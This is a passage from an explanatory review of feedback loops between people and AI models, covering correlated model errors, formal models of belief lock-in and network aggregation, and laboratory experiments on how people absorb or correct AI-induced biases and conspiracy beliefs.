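This was a small success, because answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The plain average did worse than that. Human traders did much better on a larger set of questions, partly because they could keep responding to news until each question closed. Even when Douven used market prices from August 2025, the latest date at which any of the models' training data ended, the models' average had about twice the traders' error.

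The weights also depended on how earlier questions had turned out. That information came from outside the models' answers, and the plain average did not use it.

### Where the shared errors come from

Shared training text is an obvious possible cause, since developers train on much of the same public web. If most papers on learning styles make the questionnaires look useful, models from several companies can repeat the same mistake without the companies copying from each other. But a correlation between errors cannot prove this explanation. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that shared knowledge, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce the same pattern.

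Shared methods also contribute. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, and having the same architecture added about 8. Pairs with neither in common still agreed on errors about 40% of the time. Some models may have links that aren't public. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both failed, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting them.

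Some agreement among answers has little to do with beliefs. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and its mini version chose option D only about 15–16% of the time, even after he shuffled the options. An even spread would be 25%. On Fermi questions, all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. This tendency explained about 17% of the error shared by a model's answers to the same question.

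### Hard questions and bad answer keys

A sceptic could object that these studies measure flaws in the tests. Two competent people may both fail a hard question, or both choose a cleverly written wrong option, without having learned the mistake from the same source. If the answer key is wrong, two models marked wrong for the same answer may both be right.

The objection applies strongly to some measurements. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were worth only 1.6 independent ones. It bases this estimate on how often the models' answers agreed, including when they were right, so five perfect models would count as one.

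Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only questions that both models failed. Difficulty alone would explain why both fail, but not why they choose the same wrong option. However, their comparison with random picking doesn't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for the agreement that tempting wrong answers produce. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions, one of which was TruthfulQA. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' responses to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, and so how much agreement to expect. They then measured the pair's agreement on a scale where 0 is the expected amount and 1 is the maximum.

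The excess averaged 0.17 among the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.09 among those that wrote least alike. Tempting options therefore don't explain all of the agreement. But the correction assumes that the two models in a pair fail independently, so questions that are hard for every model still add to the excess.

Bad answer keys could help explain why more accurate models seem to share more errors. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 4 of 100 questions. If a weak model makes 36 real mistakes and is also marked wrong on those four, 10% of its apparent errors are due to the key. If a strong model makes only 4 real mistakes, half of its apparent errors are due to the key. Two strong models would then appear to share many errors because both were marked wrong on the same questions, which they had answered correctly.

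Researchers who have looked for such flaws found too few to explain most of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

Among the ten hardest questions about Colombian law, one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", two depended on a document the models hadn't received, and one concerned a ruling too recent for their training data. But all ten together account for only about 12% of the models' wrong answers.

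The reason a wrong answer is tempting also matters less for a belief loop. If an answer key is wrong, the models may have made no mistake. But a false answer that attracts most authors and most models because it sounds plausible is a shared error, even if each of them arrived at it separately.

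## What happens when the average is fed back to its sources

Averaging works best when errors are independent, but in later rounds of a belief loop it combines opinions that have already influenced each other. Three formal models show when repeated averaging brings beliefs closer to the truth. Their results differ, largely because they use different assumptions about evidence and how people weigh what they hear.

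### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues model one AI and *N* − 1 users who all try to estimate the same quantity. In every round, each of them takes a new measurement with random errors that are independent and average out to zero, so anyone who relied only on her own measurements would eventually reach the truth. But the users, who never talk to each other, also learn from the AI, and the AI learns from them.

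Everyone has an estimate and a weight, which is the amount of evidence they think the estimate rests on, counted in measurements. To combine two estimates, they take the weighted average and add the two weights. This is the correct rule if the estimates rest on separate evidence. A trust parameter discounts the other party's weight, so a user whose trust in the AI is 0.2 treats an estimate with a weight of 100 as if its weight were 20. In each round:

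user's weight = her own measurements + λ₂ × AI's previous weight

AI's weight = its own measurements + λ₁ × sum of the users' previous weights

Here λ₂ is the users' trust in the AI and λ₁ is how heavily the AI's training counts each user's belief.

Suppose 100 users have one measurement each, the AI has none, and both kinds of trust are 0.2. The AI adds up a fifth of each user's weight, which gives it a weight of 20. Each user then adds a fifth of that to her own weight of 1 and gets 5. This is still cautious, since the users have 100 measurements between them. But the AI then learns from users who each have a weight of 5, and over the next three rounds each user's weight rises to 21, then 85, then 341. Without any new measurements, each user now treats the original 100 as if they were 341, because her earlier belief keeps coming back to her as the AI's.

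On each trip, the users' weight comes back to them multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, which is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 in this example. If the multiplier is below 1, the returning weight shrinks with each trip. With trust of 0.05 each way, the multiplier is 0.25 and a user's weight levels off at 1.33.

Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and that the probability of convergence to the truth is zero if the product is above 1. With *N* = 101, trust of 0.1 in each direction puts the product exactly at the threshold. Above the threshold, weights grow exponentially, while real evidence grows by only one measurement per person per round. A new measurement soon has almost no effect, so any error left in the early beliefs remains, which the researchers call "lock-in".

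Qiu and colleagues caution that even a chatbot with millions of users might not pass this threshold, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. If the AI gave each user a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), making it about as confident as the average user, the multiplier would equal λ₂. Beliefs would then lock in only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. The same formula applies to a personalized AI that learns from a single user, where beliefs lock in only if λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1.

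The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error in the final belief. For 100 users and trust of 0.2 each way, the equations imply that this error is typically 7–9% of the typical error in a single measurement. That is about as accurate as averaging everyone's first one or two measurements and ignoring all later ones. Although the loop wastes an endless supply of evidence, the final error is small because the errors in the early measurements were independent and mostly cancelled.

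Shared errors would make lock-in worse. If everyone's early evidence came from the same flawed textbook, the population would become very confident in the textbook's mistake, and better evidence would arrive too late to change many minds. The formal model excludes this case by assuming all errors are independent.

### A simulation without a right answer

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play both 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and an authority that could see everyone's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views. GPT-4.1 then placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

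Opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, had betrayed her ideals by not retiring, views started evenly balanced around 0.5 and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds. The researchers report similar results across eight runs.

The instructions probably explain some of this. They described the authority as an expert, limited each belief to fewer than ten words, and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. Such instructions would push anyone away from the middle of the scale. All the simulated people were also copies of one language model, so they shared its tendencies from the start.

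None of the four topics had a ground truth, and no new evidence arrived, so the simulation doesn't test whether the loop makes beliefs less accurate.

### What ChatGPT users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is high when two concepts picked at random from users' messages tend to lie far apart on the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

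If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It did among GPT-4 users, but it rose by a statistically significant amount among GPT-3.5 users. Across all topics, diversity fell for both models, but it rose for GPT-3.5 once the researchers removed messages that probably came from automated programs. The researchers suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot.

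The researchers then looked at the dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could study. For one of the GPT-3.5 switches, however, the trend bent slightly upwards on one alternative measure.

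They also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for language, date and other differences. Diversity appeared to fall after version switches on all six measures they tried, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline on the main measure was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07).

Several other explanations could account for the drops:

- **Users moved between models.** People may have taken some kinds of work from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 or the other way round. Qiu and colleagues think this could explain part of the difference between the two trends, though probably not the difference on moral and political topics.
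- **Different people stayed.** Users who found the answers repetitive may have left. The analysis of individual users reduces this problem but covers only the heaviest users.
- **Something else changed around the same dates.** The method can mistake other changes over time for an effect of the switch, and the GPT-4 data have a gap of four months.
- **The new version simply behaved differently.** A version that is better at one task, or that refuses more requests, would change what people ask about even if it had learned nothing from users' beliefs.

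The last explanation most weakens the lock-in interpretation. A bend at a version switch suggests that the version affects what users write. The loop also requires that users' earlier beliefs shaped the new version, but WildChat has no data on that step. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

The diversity measure captures the range of concepts in users' messages, not the accuracy of their beliefs, so even a proven drop in diversity wouldn't show whether users had become more mistaken.

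### Beliefs that spread through a network

Acemoglu and his co-authors start with people who already learn from each other. Each person receives one noisy signal about an unknown number, and no further evidence arrives. The signals are equally reliable, so the best estimate is their plain average, which the paper calls the efficient benchmark.

People don't see all the signals. In each round, they replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to. In a connected network this eventually produces a consensus, but people with many listeners influence it too much. The "learning gap" is the distance between this consensus and the efficient benchmark. It measures how badly a population uses its evidence, so the consensus can be wrong even when the gap is zero, if the signals happened to be misleading.

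An AI then joins the network. Its training gives each person a weight, and these training weights add up to 1. In each round:

AI's next answer = ρ × its present answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's present beliefs

person's next belief = (1 − β) × average of the people she listens to + β × AI's present answer

Here β is the person's reliance on the AI, and ρ measures how slowly the AI updates. At ρ = 0.9, the old answer makes up nine-tenths of each new one. The AI's first answer is an average of people's beliefs before they have talked to each other.

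Theorem 1 gives the final consensus:

consensus = (α + *zT*)*p*(0) / (1 + sum of the entries of *z*)

*z* = (1 − ρ)α[*I* − (*I* − *B*)*T*]⁻¹

In these formulas, *p*(0) is the list of initial beliefs, α is the row of training weights, *T* is the table of how much each person listens to each other person, *B* has people's reliance on the AI along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up every route a belief can take from person to person, over any number of rounds, before it next goes through the AI. The consensus is always a weighted average of the initial beliefs, and the AI only changes the weights.

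### A worked case

The numbers in this example are calculated from Theorem 1 and do not come from the paper. A population has two groups, and the majority is twice the size of the minority. People are five times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to a member of the other, a ratio known as homophily. Members of the majority then give 10/11 of their attention to their own group and 1/11 to the minority. Members of the minority give 5/7 to their own group and 2/7 to the majority.

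If everyone in the majority starts with a belief of 1 and everyone in the minority with 0, the efficient benchmark is 2/3, or 0.667. Without an AI, the consensus is 0.759, because the majority's views get repeated out of proportion to its size. The learning gap is the difference between the two, 0.092.

Now add an AI with ρ = 0.5, reliance of 0.2 in both groups, and a training weight of 0.667 on the majority, matching its share of the population. The formula gives *z* = (1.805, 0.695), whose entries sum to 2.5. The term *zTp*(0) is 1.805 × 10/11 + 0.695 × 2/7 = 1.839. The consensus is therefore (0.667 + 1.839) / 3.5 = 0.716, so the AI cuts the gap from 0.092 to 0.049.

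| Training weight on majority | Reliance: majority, minority | Consensus, fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | ρ = 0.5 | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.659 | 0.639 | 0.565 |
| 0.667 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.723 | 0.716 | 0.690 |
| 0.9 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.865 |
| 0.667 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.627 | 0.636 | 0.656 |
| 0.667 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.784 | 0.767 | 0.712 |

The AI improves on ordinary conversation whenever the consensus lies between 0.575 and 0.759. At ρ = 0.5 and equal reliance of 0.2, a training weight of 0.5 does better than proportional representation because it offsets some of the extra influence the majority already has in conversation. A weight of 0.9 increases that influence and makes the gap larger than it would be without the AI.

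### How fast the AI retrains

A developer is unlikely to know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on its AI. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore look for training weights that reduce the learning gap across a range of homophily levels and for every combination of the groups' reliance levels between 0 and 1. They call this "robust" improvement.

There is a threshold for ρ (Theorem 2). If the AI updates faster than the threshold allows, no range of training weights, however narrow, gives robust improvement, but some range does if it updates more slowly.

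The last two rows of the table illustrate why. With fast updating, a training weight of 0.667 helps when the majority relies heavily on the AI and the minority doesn't. When the minority relies heavily on it and the majority doesn't, the same weight produces a consensus of 0.784, which is worse than having no AI. With slow updating, this weight helps in both cases. A slow AI stays close to its first answer, which summarized people's beliefs before the majority had reinforced its own views, whereas a fast AI learns from beliefs that already contain that reinforcement and passes them back to people.

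Slower retraining isn't always safer. With a training weight of 0.5 and equal reliance, the gap is 0.008 under fast updating and 0.102 under slow updating, where the AI does more harm than good. Slow updating preserves the first summary, even if it is badly weighted.

Robust improvement is also a demanding test. The theorem's proof covers ranges of homophily whose upper end is more than 20 times the ratio of the group sizes. If one group is twice the size of the other, the range must include societies where people are more than 40 times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Acemoglu and his co-authors note that these conditions are sufficient for the proof but may not be necessary.

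The theorem also leaves out the main reason to retrain quickly, which is that old answers go out of date. It assumes that the unknown number never changes and that no new evidence arrives. On questions about current law or medicine, an AI that updated slowly would give more outdated answers.

### Whose beliefs the AI learns from

Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that when both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority a training weight above π²/(π² + 1) always makes matters worse. Here π is the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's, so if the majority is twice as large, the limit is 0.8. The limit equals the weight that the majority's initial beliefs would receive without an AI if the groups hardly talked to each other. Above the limit, the learning gap grows steadily as society becomes more segregated.

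Giving the minority more than half of the training weight has a less predictable effect. If reliance on the AI is low enough, the effect depends on segregation:

- In a well-mixed society, conversation already weights everyone almost fairly, so the AI overcorrects and widens the gap.
- At intermediate levels of segregation, the AI offsets the majority's extra influence and narrows the gap.
- In a highly segregated society, the gap widens again. The AI becomes almost the only connection between the groups, and in the limit the consensus depends on the training weights alone. A weight of 0.4 on the majority would lead to a consensus of 0.4, far from the benchmark of 0.667.

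A developer who wants to correct an imbalance in the training data therefore needs to know how much the groups already learn from each other, as well as how many people belong to each group.

### One AI for everyone or several local ones

Acemoglu and his co-authors then add a second topic and give each group first-hand information about only one of the two, as residents of a region might have about their own hospitals. They compare a single global aggregator, which uses the same training weights for both topics, with two local aggregators, which each cover one topic and learn only from the group with first-hand information about it. A local aggregator could be a specialized AI, a newspaper or a professional body.

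They prove that local aggregators reduce the learning gap on both topics compared with no aggregator, provided that each group relies on its own topic's aggregator more than the other group does. Replacing the local aggregators with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic (Theorem 3).

The two-group example shows the conflict. The right answer on each topic is 1, and uninformed people start at 0. A global AI's consensus beliefs on the two topics always add up to 1, because it can give one group more influence only by giving the other less. With the earlier training weight of 0.667, ρ = 0.5 and reliance of 0.2, it reaches 0.716 on the majority's topic and 0.284 on the minority's. With local aggregators, and reliance of 0.3 in the informed group and 0.1 in the other, the same population reaches 0.880 and 0.560, respectively.

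This comparison favours local aggregators by construction. It assumes that someone knows which group is informed about what, and it treats people who know nothing as confidently believing 0, when they could say that they don't know. It also prevents the global aggregator from giving different people more weight on different topics, which a language model may be able to do, as in the earlier experiments on skill selection. The local aggregators' advantage comes from learning about each topic from people who are informed about it, and one large system could in principle do the same.

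### Endless evidence and no new evidence

The two formal models describe different dangers. In the network model of Acemoglu and his co-authors, evidence is scarce, and the loop determines how much each person's share of it counts. People never become more confident, and an AI with suitable training weights leaves them better informed than conversation alone would. In the lock-in model, new evidence keeps arriving, and each user would reach the truth without the AI. The loop fails because repetition makes everyone too confident to learn from their measurements.

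A loop that keeps correcting errors needs both new evidence and people who remain willing to change their minds when they see it. New evidence does not help if people give it no weight, and without it, even a population that weighs opinions sensibly cannot do better than the information it started with.

### When errors grow from one round to the next

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, track the size of people's errors instead of the beliefs themselves. Errors pass from person to person, and social media or gossip can amplify them by a factor *g*. People get a share *u* of their information from AI. A filter removes a share *f* of the AI's error before it reaches them, and checking or forgetting removes a share *d* of all errors in each round. After the differences between people have faded:

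people's next error = (1 − *d*)[*g*(1 − *u*) × people's error + *u*(1 − *f*) × AI's error]

AI's next error = a weighted average of its present error and people's present error

At the tipping point, both errors stay constant from round to round. The second equation then requires them to be equal, and the first gives the condition for errors to shrink:

(1 − *d*)[*g*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *f*)] < 1

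This is almost the formula from the first section, with *d* as the share of error that outside evidence removes and *u* as reliance on the AI. It adds *g*, which accounts for people amplifying errors among themselves.

The condition doesn't depend on how much old data the AI keeps at each retraining, so retraining speed affects how quickly errors grow or shrink, but not whether they grow or shrink. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which is about whose initial beliefs end up in the consensus. Segregation doesn't affect the tipping point either, though errors take longer to die out in a segregated network.

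Bos and Bosi's own condition doesn't support their conclusion that a society needs more filtering the more it depends on AI. They derive this conclusion for societies where errors would shrink without AI, that is, where (1 − *d*)*g* is below 1. But such a society meets the condition without any filter, whatever its share of AI, as long as checking removes some error.

A filter is necessary only if people amplify errors faster than they check them, and then it has to remove less error as AI use rises. Suppose *g* = 1.2 and *d* = 0.1, so errors grow by 8% a round without AI. If people get 20% of their information from AI, the filter has to remove 24% of its error. At 30% it has to remove 10%, and at 50% nothing.

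AI looks this harmless because in these equations it only repeats the average error of the people it learns from, without amplifying it or adding mistakes of its own. Bos and Bosi also consider an AI with a constant error that it doesn't learn from anyone. People's error then never disappears, even if the network is stable. With *g* = 1, *d* = 0.1, no filter and half of all information from AI, people's error settles at 82% of the AI's. In another case, people check less as AI becomes more common, which lowers *d* and can push a stable society towards the tipping point.

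### What the three papers do not measure

None of these papers estimates its parameters from data. Qiu and colleagues assume the trust weights, and in their simulation they tell the artificial users how much trust to have. The WildChat data record what people typed, but not how much an answer changed their minds. Acemoglu and his co-authors prove their results for ranges of reliance, homophily and updating speed without establishing where real societies lie within those ranges. Bos and Bosi do the same for amplification, checking and filtering.

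We can therefore tell from the thresholds which quantities matter, but not which side of each threshold today's chatbots are on. Reliance is probably the easiest to measure, because an experimenter can record a person's estimate before and after she sees an AI's answer. It is harder to measure how heavily training weights each user's beliefs, because that depends on data and methods that most developers don't publish.

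## Laboratory experiments on people and models learning from each other

Experimenters can measure some of what the formal models assume, such as how an AI model changes the errors in its training data and how far people move towards its answers. In the first experiment of *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people judged whether the faces in each of 100 arrays were on average more sad or more happy. Each array had 12 faces and appeared for half a second. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The bias was largest in the first block of trials (56.7%) and mostly faded with practice.

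Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. It classified 65.3% of 300 new arrays as "more sad", so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. To find out why, they trained the network on other sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
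| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random, with 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

When the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the network predicts best by always choosing the more common label, much as low-temperature sampling does. People's judgements were noisy enough to produce a milder version of this effect. The network trained on these judgements was still about as accurate as the people. It presumably cancelled some of their scattered mistakes while amplifying the mistake they shared.

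### How much of the bias people picked up

A new group of 50 people first judged arrays alone and showed no overall bias (49.9% "more sad"). They then judged 300 more arrays. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The main measure was the answer they gave before seeing the network's. "More sad" made up 50.7% of these answers in the first block and 61.4% in the last, so people had learned the bias and were applying it to new faces.

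In a parallel chain without AI, 50 people studied the first group's judgements and then judged new arrays themselves. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, a rate not significantly different from the first group's. Another 50 people saw these answers and did not become significantly more biased.

The people in this second chain saw less biased answers and also knew that the answers came from humans. Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with false labels to separate these two influences.

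| Source of the answers | What participants believed the source was | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Labeling answers as coming from a person or an AI had a larger effect than their actual source on whether people changed their own answer on the spot. Both the label and the actual source affected how much bias people learned. People learned some bias even from other people's answers if they thought an AI had produced those answers.

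### An accurate algorithm and a biased one

The second experiment tested whether people learn accuracy as readily as bias. Glickman and Sharot showed 120 people a display of 100 moving dots for one second and asked what percentage had moved to the right. After each estimate, participants saw an algorithm's answer. One algorithm always gave the true value, another was about 25 percentage points too high on average, and a third made random errors as large as the biased one's. Each participant completed 30 trials with each algorithm.

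With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7 (*d* = 0.28). The effect size *d* expresses a difference relative to how much scores vary, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points (*d* = 0.32). The noisy algorithm produced no significant change.

Longer exposure strengthened both effects. In separate groups of 50 people who each worked with only one algorithm for five blocks, the bias reached 5.0 points (*d* = 0.72) and the average error fell by 3.6 points (*d* = 0.64). In the main experiment, the biased and accurate algorithms had equally large effects relative to people's baseline, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

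People's average error was 14.7 points with the biased algorithm and 15.0 without it, so the algorithm did not measurably increase their error. If errors follow a bell curve, a bias of 2.7 points adds only about 0.15 points to an average error of 15. The same bias matters more when someone averages many people's estimates or trains a model on them.

The result for the accurate algorithm is also limited, because the algorithm always showed the true value and so gave people perfect feedback on every trial. The experiment shows that such feedback improves judgement, but not how much people would learn from a model that is right most of the time.

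A third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. Participants were asked which of six strangers was most likely to be a financial manager. Those who saw some of the pictures chose a White man 32.4% of the time beforehand and 38.2% afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. The question has no definite right answer, so the experiment measures how much the pictures influenced participants, not whether their answers became less accurate.

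Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether it persists for at least a short time after the AI's help ends. Participants classified 60 fictitious tissue samples with advice from a simulated AI that made systematic errors, then 25 more without it. They had to judge which colour of cell was more common, a simple task that people in an earlier study had done well without help. Some still repeated the AI's errors after the advice stopped. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced this more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but even with it, people who had AI support made more errors than people who had none.

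### Passing a better solution down a chain

An algorithm can also introduce a better solution than people would find themselves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people keep such a solution as they pass it on. Participants had 15 seconds to choose eight moves through a network of six nodes, and each move won or lost points. Before choosing, they watched the previous player's moves and saw the score.

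People tend to avoid a large loss even when it leads to larger gains. This habit lowered scores on half of the 800 networks and raised them on the other half. For each network, the researchers ran one chain of eight people and another in which an algorithm replaced the second person. The algorithm was about as good as a person overall but had the opposite habit. Participants did not know whether they were watching a human or an algorithm.

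On networks where the human habit lowered scores, the person directly after the algorithm scored 31 points more than a comparable player in an all-human chain. The next person scored 13 points more, a difference that was not statistically significant, and later players had no advantage.

The researchers' regression implies that people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from human solutions with the same score. Since participants did not know who or what had produced each solution, they were probably reacting to the moves themselves. They also copied less from human players who had accepted more large losses. All-human chains improved by 3.9 points per generation where the habit of avoiding large losses lowered scores and by 8.7 where it was useful.

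*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarizes a theory that predicts this pattern. Under the theory, if each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain drifts towards what learners already expect and away from the evidence. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes experiments in which people learned a mathematical relationship from one another. Whatever relationship the first person saw, later learners moved towards forms that people prefer, such as a rising straight line. A chain like this corrects errors if the true relationship is a rising straight line and introduces them otherwise.

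### Choosing whom to copy

In a later experiment, the better solution often survived. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that divided 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines took three of the places in the first generation. These machines had learned through trial and error to accept early losses to reach much larger gains. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five predecessors and chose one to learn from. They then practised on four networks and received feedback comparing their solutions with that predecessor's.

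In nine of the 15 populations with machines, people used the machines' strategy in every later generation, while the other six populations lost it. In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The first people to learn from machines scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in all-human populations. By the last generation, this advantage had fallen to 229 points.

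Several differences from the 2022 experiment could explain why the strategy lasted. People could choose whom to copy by score and had more feedback. The machines were much better than people, and their strategy worked on nearly every network, whereas each solution in the earlier study applied to only one. In the researchers' simulation, the machines' lasting benefit disappeared when simulated people copied someone at random, which suggests that choosing whom to copy mattered.

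The researchers had also adjusted the task after pilot tests in which people found simple strategies without machines and could not learn long, precise ones. The 2025 experiment therefore shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but it does not show how often they would do so outside a laboratory.

Inefficient solutions can persist even when people see how well others scored. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, 480 people in 40 chains learned how to feed nutrients to plants in a simulated field. They could compare the scores of three predecessors before choosing one to follow, but inefficient solutions still persisted when they were intuitively appealing. The scores included a random component, which made it harder to tell a good solution from a lucky one.

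### Experiments with language models

People's existing habits also affected how they used advice from a language model. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people chose character traits for strangers based on their faces, first alone and then with advice. In two of the four experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the advice around traits the researchers had selected. Stereotypical advice increased people's gender stereotyping. Advice that contradicted stereotypes could reverse it, but this influence spread less well than the influence of stereotypical advice. Such advice was more persuasive when GPT-3.5 explained its recommendation.

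These first impressions have no ground truth, so the experiments do not show that people became more accurate. But they suggest that people resist corrections more than they resist errors that fit what they already think.

Language models may also amplify biases, as the image-recognition network did. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that, when judging competence, GPT-4o and other models relied more on faces than people did. However, the researchers had told the models to rely on their instincts when uncertain, which may have increased the effect.

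In an experiment with 1,364 people, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that input from a language model improved the accuracy of people's answers but more than doubled their overconfidence. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, unwarranted confidence stops people from learning from new evidence.

Recent experiments have also put language models into longer chains. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passes texts through a series of models and involves people only at the end, to evaluate the results. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) puts a person in charge of planning, writing, reviewing or revising a text while AI does the rest. Creative writing has no ground truth, so this design cannot show whether errors grow or shrink.

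### Retraining on answers that a model influenced

Glickman and Sharot's network learned from people and then taught others, but they didn't retrain it on the answers of those it had taught. The machines in both experiments by Brinkmann and colleagues appeared only once. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) measured how people respond to models of different quality to estimate the effects of repeated retraining.

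Participants packed a virtual knapsack, choosing among 18 items to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit. Those without help achieved 90.9% of the best possible value on average. Others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose own solutions averaged between 72% and 92%. People who saw the worst model's recommendations achieved 89.4%, and those who saw the best model's achieved 92.6%.

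People therefore did much better than the worst model but hardly better than the best one. A new model trained on the solutions people submitted with the worst model would start at about 89%. People would improve on that model too, and the process would level off at around 92%. By this estimate, the loop corrects most of a bad model's error but ends only slightly above what people achieve alone.

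The task made correction unusually easy because the screen showed the value of both the participant's solution and the model's. Even so, people sometimes submitted a solution worse than the model's. Bonuses for better solutions made no significant difference, but the researchers varied the bonuses only for people working without a model.

Sühr and colleagues ran a single round and inferred the later ones from it. They trained their six models on optimal solutions but assumed that future models would exactly reproduce the quality of people's submissions. The network trained on judgements of faces shows how this assumption can fail, because it turned a bias of 3 points into one of 15. People might improve on a model's answers in every round and still end up with worse answers over time if retraining enlarges the errors they leave. A developer who scores each new model by its agreement with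 people's submissions could not detect this decline.

All these tasks were also short and simple. The 2022 chain experiment took each participant about an hour, and the 2025 one took a median of 14 minutes. Few people have firm opinions about moving dots or virtual knapsacks, so their judgements on these may shift more easily than a teacher's long-held belief in learning styles.

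## When a chatbot corrects its user and when it agrees with the error

Beliefs in conspiracy theories are a harder test of a chatbot's influence than judgments about moving dots. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and earlier attempts to change their minds with evidence had mostly failed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, were the first to show that a conversation with a language model could change believers' minds. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and had them talk to GPT-4 Turbo.

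Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. The model summarized this in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant and the model then had three rounds of conversation, lasting 8.4 minutes on average. In the debunking group, the model received the participant's reasons and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them against the theory. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

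Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, the debunking group's belief had not recovered after ten days or two months. Most of that group remained believers, however, and only 27.4% ended up below the midpoint of the scale.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. A few participants (1.2%) had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and their belief did not fall significantly even though the model had the same instruction. This suggests that the conversations moved people towards the truth rather than simply making them doubt everything, but the group was too small for a precise estimate.

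### When there is little to refute a theory with

A model can learn from decades of refutations of conspiracy theories about the moon landing, but none have been written for an event that happened last week. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and one after the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each took place within 11 days of the event, and together they included 1,514 participants who held conspiratorial beliefs about it.

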